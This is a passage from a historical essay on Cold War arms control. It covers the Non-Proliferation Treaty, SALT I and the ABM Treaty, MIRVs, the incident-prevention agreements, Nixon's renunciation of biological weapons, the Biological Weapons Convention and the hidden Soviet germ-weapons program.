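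In North Korea, inspectors detected cheating. The country joined the treaty in 1985 but did not let inspectors in under a full safeguards agreement until 1992. Their samples soon indicated that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. When the IAEA asked to visit two suspected waste sites, North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty, then suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. In 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium program, but the agreement collapsed in 2002. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

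Better inspection could have helped in Iraq. In North Korea, other governments had years of warning but found no effective way to stop the program that they were willing to carry out. An attack on North Korea's reactor might have started a war in which its artillery could hit Seoul. The 1946 plan had also left open who would act on a warning.

### The extension of 1995

Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty called for a conference after 25 years to decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. By then South Africa had dismantled the six bombs it had built in secret and joined as a non-nuclear state. On 11 May 1995 the members made the treaty permanent.

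Many non-nuclear members wanted something in return for the extension, so the conference also agreed on stronger reviews of the treaty every five years, set a goal of completing a ban on all nuclear tests by 1996, and called for a Middle East free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. None of these commitments was a condition of the extension. Non-nuclear members could still withdraw individually, but they could no longer use the treaty's approaching expiry to press the nuclear powers to disarm.

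## 1969 to 1979: limits on strategic weapons and détente

On 1 July 1968, the day the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature, Johnson announced that the United States and the Soviet Union would discuss limits on their own strategic weapons, the missiles and bombers that could reach each other's territory. In August Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia, and Johnson postponed the talks. They began in November 1969 under Richard Nixon and became central to détente, the easing of relations between the superpowers in the 1970s.

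### Why limits had become negotiable

In 1964 Johnson had proposed freezing the number of strategic missiles, but the Soviets refused because a freeze would have kept them far behind. By 1969 they had nearly caught up. The United States had added no missiles since 1967, when it had 1,054 on land and 656 in submarines. The Soviet Union was adding about 200 land-based missiles a year and took the lead in that category, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*. The Soviets could now accept a freeze without being left behind. The United States wanted one because, according to its own briefing notes, *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), it had no plans to build more land-based launchers, so the Soviet lead would grow without an agreement.

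Additional missiles had also become less useful. In a speech reproduced as *Mutual Deterrence*, McNamara (1967) used the term "assured destruction" for the ability to do unacceptable damage to any attacker, even after absorbing a first strike. He estimated that 400 one-megaton weapons would destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons. The political scientists Lieber and Press (2016), who doubt that nuclear stalemates last, accept that by the mid-1960s neither side could have disarmed the other.

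Satellites removed the need for on-site inspections, the obstacle that had defeated the 1946 plan and had kept underground explosions out of the test ban. Each country could already photograph the other's missile silos without permission, so a treaty that relied on these photographs would not expose either side any further. Silos also take a long time to dig and are hard to hide, so each side would have time to respond if the other cheated. And because many missiles were in submarines at sea, an enemy that knew where every silo was still could not destroy the whole force.

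### Why limit defense?

The Soviet Union was building an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system around Moscow, and many members of Congress wanted an American one. ABM systems used radars to track incoming warheads and nuclear-armed interceptors to destroy them. It seems odd to treat defenses as more dangerous than the missiles they stop, and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, said publicly in 1967 that defenses saved lives and did not cause the arms race.

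The case against defending cities from missiles is that the defense is most valuable to the side that attacks first, and the other side knows this. Suppose each side has 100 missiles and a defense that can stop 25 of them. If the enemy attacks first with all 100, 75 get through and the defense has accomplished little. But if a country attacks first and destroys 70 of the enemy's missiles, only 30 remain to retaliate, and only five of those get through.

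McNamara expected the Soviets to respond to an American missile defense by building more missiles. In an internal discussion, he estimated that if the United States built a $10 billion system and the Soviets did nothing, an American first strike would lead to the deaths of 70 million people in the Soviet Union but only 15 million in the United States. He thought the Soviets would have to add enough weapons to threaten about 80 million Americans again. The United States was already reacting this way to Moscow's missile defense. The National Academies' *Strategic Defensive Arms Control* describes McNamara's proposal to overwhelm that defense with missiles that each carried several warheads and would cost much less than the defenses they defeated.

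At a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, McNamara tried to convince Kosygin to limit missile defenses, but Kosygin was still reluctant. "What an insane road we are both following," McNamara said that month (quoted in National Security Archive, 2021). In September, under pressure from Congress, he announced a "thin" American system to protect cities against a small Chinese attack, but most of his speech explained why a larger one would be a mistake.

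Nixon redirected the missile defense system to protect mainly missile silos and renamed it Safeguard. Defending silos, unlike defending cities, preserves the ability to retaliate, which makes a first strike less attractive. But many scientists doubted that Safeguard could do even this, because it relied on a few large radars that an attacker could easily destroy. In August 1969 the Senate approved the first phase by a tie-breaking vote, 51 to 50. Both governments now faced the cost of a race in defenses as well as missiles.

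### The agreements of May 1972

Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972, known together as SALT I after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. The ABM Treaty had no time limit, while the Interim Agreement on offensive missiles was to last five years. The figures below come from the U.S. Department of State's (1972) letter explaining both agreements to Nixon.

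| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based intercontinental missile launchers | 1,054 | about 1,618 |
| Submarine missile launchers, at most | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines, at most | 44 | 62 |
| Missile interceptors at defended sites, at most | 200 | 200 |
| Long-range bombers | no limit | no limit |
| Warheads on each missile | no limit | no limit |

To reach the submarine ceilings, each side had to retire older launchers as it added new ones. The Soviets could have more land-based and submarine launchers, but the Americans had more bombers and warheads. The Soviets also accepted a freeze on their heaviest missiles, whose carrying capacity worried American planners.

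The ABM Treaty banned nationwide missile defenses and any groundwork for them. Each side could defend its capital and one area of missile silos, with up to 100 interceptors at each. The two sites had to be at least 1,300 kilometers apart so that they could not grow into a regional shield. Early-warning radars had to be at the edge of the country and face outward. The treaty also banned testing mobile, sea-based and space-based defenses. The US Senate approved it 88 to 2.

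In 1974 the two countries reduced the allowance to one site each. The United States shut down its only site, in North Dakota, soon after finishing it, because one site was of little military use. The treaty was easier to sign than its importance suggests, because neither country knew how to build a defense that could stop a heavy attack. But without the treaty, each would have had to plan for the possibility that the other would build one.

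### Letting the other side look

Both sides relied on satellites instead of inspectors to check compliance, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet* (2022) explains. The treaties protected satellites and similar methods, which they called "national technical means." Neither side could interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately conceal weapons from them. Existing building practices didn't have to change, however, so a shipyard that already built submarines under a roof could continue to do so. Khrushchev had rejected Eisenhower's Open Skies plan as spying in 1955, but in 1972 his successors agreed not to obstruct similar surveillance from orbit.

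A joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission, dealt with suspicious activity. The official American account in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* reports that whenever the United States raised a concern, the Soviets either stopped the activity or provided information that eased the concern. Critics were less satisfied, and the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* lists new Soviet silos among the alleged violations, although Moscow said they were launch control centers. The clearest violation was a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside the Soviet Union, which American satellites found under construction in 1983. Moscow admitted in 1989, after six years of argument, that the radar violated the treaty.

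### Three warheads on one missile

Satellites can count silos but not the warheads inside a missile's nose cone. This was a serious gap because the United States was fitting its missiles with multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), warheads that separate in flight and hit different targets.

Suppose each side has 100 missiles in silos, and each warhead has a 70% chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at.

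| | One warhead per missile | Three warheads per missile |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles the attacker fires | 100 | 34 |
| Missiles the victim has left | about 30 | about 30 |
| Missiles the attacker has left | 0 | 66 |
| Warheads left, attacker and victim | 0 and about 30 | 198 and about 90 |

With one warhead per missile, the attacker uses up its whole force and leaves the victim with 30 missiles. With three warheads per missile, the attacker needs only 34 missiles to aim one warhead at every silo. It still has 66 missiles, more than twice the victim's 30. If it instead fires 67 missiles and aims two warheads at each silo, it keeps 33 missiles and leaves the victim with only about nine.

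If each missile has n warheads and each warhead destroys a silo with probability q, one missile destroys n × q enemy missiles on average. When that number is below 1, the attacker uses more missiles than it destroys. In this example, the number rises from 0.7 to 2.1. Both sides have the same number of missiles in each case, so equal ceilings on launchers would not have solved the problem. Schelling's argument that larger forces are harder to disarm assumed one warhead per missile.

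The example leaves out submarines and bombers, and even 90 warheads could destroy dozens of cities, so a first strike was still unsafe with MIRVs. But MIRVs gave a government in a crisis more to lose by waiting, especially the Soviet government, which kept most of its strategic warheads in silos. The danger also depended on accuracy. If each warhead had only a 30% chance of destroying a silo, a missile carrying three would destroy 0.9 missiles on average, and the attacker would still use more missiles than it destroyed. Both countries spent the decade making their warheads more accurate.

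The delay in negotiations after the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia had made it harder to ban MIRVs, multiple warheads on one missile that can each hit a different target. The United States first tested them in August 1968, days before the invasion, and began to deploy them in 1970, during the negotiations. That year the Americans proposed a ban with on-site inspection, which Moscow was certain to reject. The Soviets proposed to ban production and deployment but allow testing, which would have let them catch up with American testing. According to the State Department's 1972 letter, the Interim Agreement allowed the United States to continue installing its new missiles. MIRVs were originally meant to overwhelm Soviet missile defenses, which the ABM Treaty now limited to 200 interceptors.

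By the late 1970s, the United States had three warheads on each of 550 Minuteman missiles and about ten on each of 496 Poseidon submarine missiles, or roughly 6,600 warheads on 1,046 launchers. The Soviet Union began deploying its own MIRVs in the mid-1970s, on larger missiles that could carry more. Henry Kissinger, who had directed Nixon's policy in the talks, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about what a world with MIRVs would be like.

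### Accidents and collisions

During the talks, the two delegations also set up a working group on accidental war. Its work led to the *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*, which the two governments signed in September 1971. Each promised to guard against unauthorized use of its weapons and to tell the other at once about any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion. Each would also report unidentified objects on its missile warning systems if they might create a risk of war, and announce test launches that would leave its territory in the other's direction. In 1958 Gromyko had complained about American bombers taking off because of meteors on radar, and the agreement at least gave each government a way to ask about such incidents. But each government decided for itself whether an incident was serious enough to report, and a missile attack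 would leave very little time to ask.

As the Soviet fleet expanded in the 1960s, American and Soviet ships followed, threatened and sometimes hit each other. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 required ships to take steps to avoid collisions, stay out of the other side's formations and keep a safe distance when spying, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Naval officers negotiated it in two sessions of nine days each. *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* notes that, at American insistence, the agreement contained no rules for encounters between submarines. Some of the most dangerous encounters therefore continued.

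The Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016) reports that incidents fell substantially in the agreement's first decade. The two navies met every year to review complaints, and both changed their behavior. Winkler's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (2022) quotes Navy Secretary John Lehman saying in 1983 that the agreement had "worked very well". Lehman said the Soviets had stopped some kinds of harassment and the Americans had changed how their aircraft approached Soviet bombers.

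### SALT II and the end of détente

The Interim Agreement was meant to give the two sides time to negotiate a fuller treaty. Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed that treaty, SALT II, in June 1979. It would have limited each side to 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250, and limited missiles with MIRVs for the first time. Neither side could see inside the other's nose cones, so the negotiators agreed to count every missile of a type tested with multiple warheads as carrying them. But each side could keep 820 such missiles on land, some with as many as ten warheads, so the treaty would have left both with thousands of warheads aimed at silos.

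The SALT II treaty was already in trouble in the Senate when Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote, and it never ratified the treaty, although both governments said they would respect the treaty's main limits.

Détente had been weakening for years. The Soviets thought it allowed them to support revolutions abroad, and their aid to armed movements and governments in Angola and Ethiopia convinced many Americans that Moscow was exploiting it. Even when détente was at its height, in October 1973, the United States put its nuclear forces on higher alert to warn the Soviets against sending troops into the Arab–Israeli war.

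### Stability or continued competition?

In *The Revolution that Failed*, Green argues that American leaders never behaved as if the nuclear stalemate was secure. They bought weapons that could destroy Soviet missiles and planned for a long nuclear war while they negotiated. In Green's view, the talks produced little more than "force caps at very high numbers", with the possible exception of the ABM Treaty. Green and Austin Long, another political scientist, argued in 2017 that Soviet leaders also worried about whether their forces would survive. In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press explain such competition by noting that deterrence is "neither automatic nor permanent", because new technology can expose forces that were once safe.

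Perkovich (2021), in *Nuclear Revolution Theory Survives Attack*, replies that the search for nuclear advantage achieved almost nothing. In October 1969 Nixon secretly put nuclear forces on alert worldwide to get Moscow to pressure North Vietnam, but Soviet leaders did not change course. Perkovich credits the ABM Treaty and the later limits on missiles with preventing an even more wasteful arms race and stabilizing the competition for thirty years. He also attributes much of the competition to weapons laboratories, military services and members of Congress pursuing their own interests.

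Green is more convincing about what the governments bought, and Perkovich about how little they gained from it. The absence of war does not show that the agreements prevented one, and Green acknowledges that the peace has several possible explanations. Of the agreements, the ABM Treaty is the most likely to have lowered the danger, because it limited defenses that would have made a first strike more tempting. MIRVs increased the danger, and SALT I did not restrict them. The agreements on accidents and naval incidents probably made a war by mistake less likely, but they could not prevent the two governments from confronting each other over other countries' wars.

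Some habits of the 1970s survived the end of détente. In April 1980, Soviet ships and aircraft harassed an American ship, the *Harlan County*, in the Barents Sea. The head of the US Navy considered postponing that year's review of the Incidents at Sea Agreement, but a Pentagon lawyer argued that the review was the proper place to complain. The American delegation went to Moscow in May, less than five months after the invasion of Afghanistan, but declined the usual lavish entertainment outside the city. Their hosts were offended and, according to Winkler, kept pointing out that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

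## 1969 to 1975: how biological weapons were renounced and banned

American and Soviet negotiators opened the SALT talks on 17 November 1969. Eight days later, Nixon renounced biological weapons without asking the Soviet Union for anything in return.

The United States had been preparing for biological warfare since 1942. The Army had laboratories at Fort Detrick in Maryland and a production plant at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas. It stocked agents that killed people, agents that only made them ill and agents that attacked crops. The stocks decayed, so the Army had to keep replacing them. The United States had never used these weapons in war. It also had about 30,000 tons of chemical agents, which the Pentagon considered more important. Officials and protesters usually grouped the two programs together as "CBW", for chemical and biological warfare.

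### What prompted the review

Most of the bad publicity came from the chemical program. In March 1968, nerve agent from an open-air test at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah drifted over grazing land. *Biological warfare*, a book review by the weapons scholar Jonathan Tucker in Issues in Science and Technology, reports 3,000 dead sheep; other counts exceed 6,000 killed or injured. In Vietnam, American forces were using herbicides and were combining tear gas with lethal weapons. Many governments thought this use of tear gas violated the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of poison gas and germs in war. The United States had signed the Protocol, but the Senate had never approved it.

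Melvin Laird, Nixon's secretary of defense, expected the criticism to grow. On 30 April 1969 he asked Kissinger, the national security adviser, for an immediate study. Morton Halperin, Schelling's co-author on arms control, had joined Kissinger's staff and supported the request. On 28 May Kissinger ordered the study in National Security Study Memorandum 59 (NSSM 59). *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler 2001) reproduces the main documents.

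Two events in July increased the pressure. On 8 July, nerve agent leaked at an American depot on Okinawa and exposed about two dozen Americans. None died, but the leak revealed that the United States kept chemical weapons on the island. On 10 July, Britain presented a draft treaty at the disarmament talks in Geneva, and the United States would have to take a position on it. Fred Mulley, the minister responsible, told Parliament that the treaty would ban the use, production and possession of biological weapons, according to Hansard's *Chemical and Biological Warfare*.

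### The argument inside the government

Laird told his staff to stop using the term "CBW" because it lumped two separate programs together. The Pentagon's contribution to the study was late, and Kissinger extended the deadline to 5 October. The U.S. Department of State's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* records a handwritten note in which Laird reminded one of his officials that he had requested the study himself and was "most interested in it". Laird's office eventually recommended keeping only defensive research, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, disagreed.

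Scientists outside the Pentagon also wanted to end the program. Over the summer the President's Science Advisory Committee recommended that the United States renounce offensive biological warfare and destroy its stocks. Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, urged Kissinger to accept this recommendation in October. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, a former colleague of Kissinger's, sent him papers arguing that the weapons were risky and of little use.

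For a meeting of senior officials on 30 October, the National Security Council staff summarized the choices and the likely position of each agency.

| Option | Staff assessment | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Keep lethal and incapacitating weapons | Unacceptable political cost and no military advantage to offset it | Possibly the Joint Chiefs |
| Keep only incapacitating weapons | Useful mainly for striking first at a poorly defended enemy | Possibly the Joint Chiefs |
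| Research for offense and defense | High political cost and doubtful military value | Possibly the Joint Chiefs |
| Research for defense only | Enough to meet the threat | All other agencies |

At the National Security Council meeting on 18 November, General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, argued for keeping the weapons. He thought they would deter other countries from using disease against the United States and let the president retaliate in kind if deterrence failed. Supporters of offensive research also thought it would reduce the risk of an enemy surprising the United States with a new weapon.

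The staff had already answered much of this case. To retaliate with disease, the United States would have to detect the attack, identify the attacker, and then wait for its own biological agents to make people ill. Such retaliation would probably achieve no military objective. In an all-out war with the Soviet Union, nuclear weapons would already have done the damage. A secret attack could kill a large part of the American population but might never be traced, so the staff had more confidence in public health measures and better warning devices than in retaliation.

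Wheeler's argument was stronger for chemical weapons, which act quickly. If Soviet troops used gas in Europe, an American reply in kind would force them to fight in masks and protective clothing too. Laird's office wanted to keep a chemical force for this purpose.

### What Nixon gave up and what he kept

Nixon announced his decision at the White House on 25 November 1969. He said that biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics (Nixon, 1969, *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*). He pledged that the United States would never use them, even in retaliation. He also ordered the Defense Department to recommend how to dispose of the stocks, and supported the principles of the British draft convention.

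The secret order behind the announcement, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), limited the biological program to defensive research but allowed scientists to study offensive uses when they needed to know what to defend against. Nixon renounced only the first use of chemical weapons, keeping the stockpile for retaliation and exempting tear gas and herbicides. Wampler wrongly describes the decision as also ending the offensive chemical program.

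By July 1970 Laird was planning to cut biological research from about $20 million a year to $10 million. The Pentagon would also hand its Fort Detrick laboratories and the Pine Bluff plant to the government's health department.

### The gap left by toxins

The November decision did not settle what to do about toxins, which are produced by living things but act like chemicals. If toxins counted as chemical weapons, the Army could keep them for retaliation. But it could make them only by biological processes, so it would have to go on growing dangerous organisms for weapons after the president had renounced biological warfare.

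In December, Michael Guhin of Kissinger's staff recommended that the government class toxins as chemicals. DuBridge agreed because toxins, unlike germs, cannot reproduce. The classification was scientifically reasonable, but it would have created a large exception to the renunciation. On 31 December Kissinger ordered a second study.

The government could keep all toxins, keep only those that chemists made without living organisms, or give up toxins altogether. According to Wampler, the Joint Chiefs wanted to be free to develop and stockpile toxins made by either method. Laird's office seemed to favor research into chemical production, which was not yet possible. Allowing only chemically produced toxins would have made the same substance legal or illegal depending on how it was made, and an outsider examining a sample might not have been able to tell which method had been used.

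On 14 February 1970 Nixon gave up all toxin weapons, and the written order that followed covered both methods of production. Hansard's *Biological Weapons Toxins* (1970) records that by the end of April Britain wanted its draft treaty to include toxins. The final treaty also covered both methods, banning toxins "whatever their origin or method of production".

### Why Nixon did it

Nixon kept chemical weapons, which the armed forces valued, and gave up biological weapons, which most of his advisers thought had little military use. That choice is the best evidence of his motives. The accidents at Dugway and on Okinawa and the complaints about Vietnam all involved chemicals, so if public anger had decided the matter, we would expect him to have given up chemical weapons first.

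In Issues in Science and Technology, Tucker disputes this low opinion of biological weapons. He points out that large field trials had shown the agents' effects to be fairly predictable, and he calls the threat of global epidemics a "red herring" because none of the agents in the American arsenal was contagious. These are good objections to Nixon's public explanation, but they are weaker against the private case, because the staff accepted that a small amount of agent could infect hundreds of square miles. They mainly doubted that killing enemy civilians slowly would help a country that could already destroy cities with nuclear weapons.

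Nuclear weapons therefore made biological weapons easier for the United States to give up, and gave it a reason to want other countries to do the same. The staff noted that germ weapons were relatively cheap and that almost any industrial country could make them. If they spread as a "poor man's atomic bomb", weaker states could threaten the United States with mass death. Tucker finds it plausible that Nixon wanted to persuade those states that the weapons were not worth having, even though American tests had shown how deadly they could be. But the staff summary does not list this motive among its arguments, so there is less evidence for it than for the view that the weapons had little military value.

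Tucker also suggests that Nixon wanted to deflect criticism of the Vietnam War while protecting the chemical program. The wording of the decision fits this explanation, since it officially abolished the term "CBW", as Laird had wanted, and made it easier to defend chemical weapons separately. Nixon also wanted credit for the decision. His chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, wrote in his diary that Nixon had Kissinger tell White House staff that Johnson could not have achieved this.

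Tucker thinks revulsion at poison and disease helps explain why countries have so rarely used biological weapons. In Washington, revulsion probably mattered mostly as a political drawback, which the staff counted against every option except defensive research. It also helps explain the timing. The government had not reviewed its policy for more than 15 years when public criticism forced Nixon to make a decision. The weapons' low military value made the decision easy.

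### How the treaty followed

Nixon's decision did not bind other countries, and a later president could reverse it. Britain's draft offered a way to make the commitment permanent, but the Soviet Union and its allies wanted one treaty covering both chemical and biological weapons. They presented their own draft in September 1969 and warned that a separate biological treaty might intensify the chemical arms race. According to the negotiating history in the U.S. Department of State's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*, the Americans replied that many countries kept chemical weapons as a deterrent and would not give them up without reliable assurance that others had done so too. The United States did not want a biological ban to wait for that.

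Many neutral countries also opposed separating biological from chemical weapons. The ICRC's *The Biological Weapons Convention* credits the American renunciation with making it easier for them and the Soviet bloc to accept a separate treaty. The Soviet Union still held out for more than a year after the announcement, until it submitted a draft limited to biological weapons and toxins on 30 March 1971. The superpowers presented identical texts in August, and the General Assembly endorsed the treaty in December by 110 votes to none. France abstained, partly because it thought the controls were inadequate. China did not sign and later called the treaty a "sham".

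### What the Convention forbids

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972. Its members promise "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or keep biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective, medical or other peaceful purposes. They also promise not to have weapons or equipment designed to use such agents for hostile purposes.

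The Convention bans germs according to their intended use and contains no list of prohibited organisms. A laboratory may keep a dangerous organism to develop a vaccine, but not to fill a weapon. The ban therefore covers organisms nobody has discovered or made yet. But an inspector who finds a dangerous culture has not necessarily found a violation, and would have to work out what it was for.

Members had nine months from the treaty's entry into force to destroy their stocks or convert them to peaceful use. They may not help anyone else acquire biological weapons, and they must prohibit such activities on their own territory. They also promise to keep negotiating a chemical weapons ban. A member can withdraw on the same terms as under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

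### What the negotiators left out

The final text was weaker than the British draft in several ways.

| | British draft, 1969 | Convention, 1972 |
|---|---|---|
| Use in war | Expressly banned | No express ban in the articles |
| Research aimed at making weapons | Banned | Not mentioned |
| Complaint that a country has used the weapons | UN secretary-general investigates | Security Council may investigate |
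| Routine inspection | None | None |

An express ban on use mattered because many countries had joined the Geneva Protocol while reserving the right to retaliate in kind. Britain wanted to override those reservations. The Soviet draft, the basis for the final text, left the ban on use to the Protocol. British negotiators spent much of 1971 trying to restore an express ban and won only part of what they wanted. The Convention does make retaliation with biological weapons illegal indirectly, because it bans countries from ever possessing them.

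The ban on research was probably dropped because nobody could find a workable way to define what it covered. Scientists may need to know how an enemy would attack in order to test a vaccine or a mask, and Nixon's order specifically protected such work. Another government could have used the British wording to accuse American defensive laboratories of violating the treaty. Leitenberg (1984), in *Research and Development in (C)BW*, examined whether offensive and defensive research could be separated, a question he had begun to study in 1969–70, during the negotiations.

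Britain had never proposed routine inspection, so the negotiators did not have to remove it. Hansard's *Geneva Disarmament Committee Draft Treaty* (1969) records George Thomson, a minister answering for the Foreign Office, telling Parliament that inspection of biological sites would have to be too intrusive. Satellites can count missile silos but cannot show what is growing in a vaccine factory, so inspectors would have needed access to many ordinary laboratories and plants, where they could have learned commercial secrets and the weaknesses of a country's defenses.

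Britain proposed that the secretary-general automatically investigate any complaint that a country had used biological weapons. The final treaty instead sent complaints to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union and the other permanent members could veto an investigation. Joseph Godber, a British minister, called the result the "best available compromise" in Hansard (1971). The same veto had been central to the dispute over the Baruch Plan, but this time the West accepted it.

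In the model of the transparency–security trade-off, a government will not sign an agreement unless it can detect cheating in time to respond. The United States signed the Biological Weapons Convention without that ability because it had already decided that it was better off without biological weapons whatever the Soviet Union did, so a treaty could only improve its position. But a government that valued the weapons could also sign with little fear of getting caught, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its program after signing.

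### Ratification and the CIA's stock

The Senate took more than two years to approve the Convention because senators first wanted to settle whether the Geneva Protocol covered tear gas and herbicides. They approved both agreements unanimously in December 1974, and the Convention took effect on 26 March 1975.

That September a Senate committee investigating the intelligence agencies heard that the CIA had kept a small stock of biological agents and toxins, in apparent violation of Nixon's orders. The stock fitted inside a CIA building in the United States, so nobody had needed to hide a factory from satellites or foreign inspectors. In January 1976 the heads of all federal departments and agencies certified to President Gerald Ford that they were in full compliance with the Convention as of 26 December, the deadline for destroying the last stocks.

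## 1971 to 2026: Soviet violation of the biological weapons ban and the failure to verify it

When the Soviet Union ratified the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975, it declared that it had no biological weapons. In fact, it had run a biological weapons program since 1928 and was greatly enlarging it. The Communist Party's Central Committee had approved the expansion at the end of 1971, a few months before Soviet diplomats signed the treaty, according to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014).

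The weapons scholars Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas spent about a decade interviewing former Soviet scientists for a history of the program. The Russian archives on the decision are still closed. Most of what outsiders know comes from those scientists, from defectors and from a set of Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992.

### Why Moscow expanded the program

The push came largely from scientists. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist who advised the Politburo, knew that Soviet biology had fallen far behind the West's and wanted money for genetic engineering, then a new field. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports a remark attributed to Ovchinnikov that party leaders would not pay for ten new drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support".

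Some Soviet officers shared the doubts of Nixon's advisers. They thought the existing program had achieved little and that nuclear weapons made it unnecessary. General Yefim Smirnov, the military doctor who ran the program, disagreed, and Ovchinnikov gave him the new argument that the Americans might be the first to make weapons with genetic engineering. Brezhnev left most such decisions to the armed forces, which habitually copied any new American technology.

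Nobody outside Russia knows how the military meant to use the weapons. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) describes a plan to follow a nuclear attack on American cities with waves of plague. But Leitenberg found no evidence of a missile warhead for germs, and the Soviet bombs and spray tanks could not have reached the continental United States, apart from Alaska. Europe and China were more likely targets. In lecture slides published by CISSM, a research center at the University of Maryland, he also suggests that the weapons bureaucracy may have run out of control.

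### How it stayed hidden

The program had 40 to 50 research and production sites, by Leitenberg's count. Many belonged to Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization that made medical products and secretly answered to the military. Others belonged to the ministries of defense, agriculture and health. Kanatjan Alibekov, a deputy director of Biopreparat later known as Ken Alibek, estimated that about 70,000 people worked on biological weapons, some 40,000 of them at Biopreparat, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology.

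Most of these people were not supposed to know what the work was for. Biopreparat's cover story for the public was that its institutes did civilian research, which was true of about 15% of the work. It told staff with some clearance that the institutes were preparing defenses against germ attack. Only a few officially knew about the weapons. At one large virus institute, 30 of the 4,200 employees did, though one senior scientist thought anyone who worked there would have had to be very naive not to guess. Pravda reported that the Convention had taken effect but did not print the articles that listed what it banned.

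The Soviet Union also kept at least seven or eight factories ready to produce thousands of tons of agent within a year of an order. These factories could make ordinary products in the meantime, so satellite photographs did not reveal their purpose. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call American intelligence on the program in the 1970s "meager and often of dubious value", as quoted in FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

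### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed people nearby. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Matthew Meselson, the biologist who had advised Kissinger in 1969, considered this explanation plausible in the 1980s, when he had no access to the city. In the 1990s, he led an investigation which found that most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant, a pattern that contaminated meat could not explain. His team could document 66 deaths, but New Paradigms Forum's *Biosecurity, Biological Weapons Nonproliferation, and Their Future* puts the toll at more than 100.

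The Carter and Reagan administrations protested six or seven times. The Soviet foreign ministry replied that the United States was harming the Convention, or détente. A complaint to the Security Council would have faced a Soviet veto.

### The defectors and Gorbachev's denials

Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and gave Western governments their first detailed inside account of the Soviet biological weapons program. (Leitenberg dates the defection to October, Zilinskas to March.) By then the Politburo had been discussing the program for almost three years. The superpowers were negotiating a ban on chemical weapons, and Soviet leaders expected it to bring foreign inspectors onto Soviet sites. They planned to destroy the stocks of biological weapons and the machines that filled the bombs, but keep the research. The military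 repeatedly obtained extensions, and destruction apparently began only in late 1989. Still, the prospect of inspections under another treaty had prompted the Politburo to act, which the Biological Weapons Convention had not done in eleven years.

The United States and Britain protested in the spring of 1990 and offered to settle the matter quietly. (Leitenberg's testimony dates the protest to mid-March, but his slides date it to 15 May.) When Alibek brought a draft reply to the Soviet foreign ministry, Deputy Minister Victor Karpov told him he knew that "none of what is written here is true".

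Between May 1990 and July 1991, Western leaders and officials raised the Soviet biological weapons program with Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as fifteen times. Gorbachev denied that it existed, although Politburo papers show that he knew about it. His denial is hard to explain, because he agreed to give up thousands of tanks and missiles in the same period. Leitenberg's best explanation is that the military lied to him about the details, that he was politically weak and increasingly dependent on hard-liners, and that Washington and London did not want to weaken him further.

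### Yeltsin's admission and the failed inspections

In early 1992, under American pressure, Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had run an offensive biological weapons program. In April he ordered it to end. He had promised to dismiss the officials who had run it, several of whom had advised him to continue it, but he never dismissed them.

More defectors, including Alibek, reported that the work was still going on. In September 1992 the United States and Britain persuaded Russia to sign the Trilateral Statement. In it, Russia acknowledged that the violation had lasted until March 1992 and promised access to its military laboratories. Western experts visited some Russian sites between 1992 and 1994, and aid programs later helped convert Biopreparat's institutes to civilian work and opened them to foreigners.

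The visits were supposed to be reciprocal, which Britain had opposed, and reciprocity soon became an obstacle. Russian negotiators demanded access to American military medical laboratories overseas, and insisted that the three governments agree on definitions and detailed rules before anyone visited a Russian military site. Each demand sounded fair, since the United States would not have admitted inspectors without rules either, but together they stopped the inspections. The talks ended in 1996. The three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg testified to Congress in 2014. Under Vladimir Putin, the Russian government resumed denying that there had ever been an offensive program.

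### Did American disinformation encourage the program?

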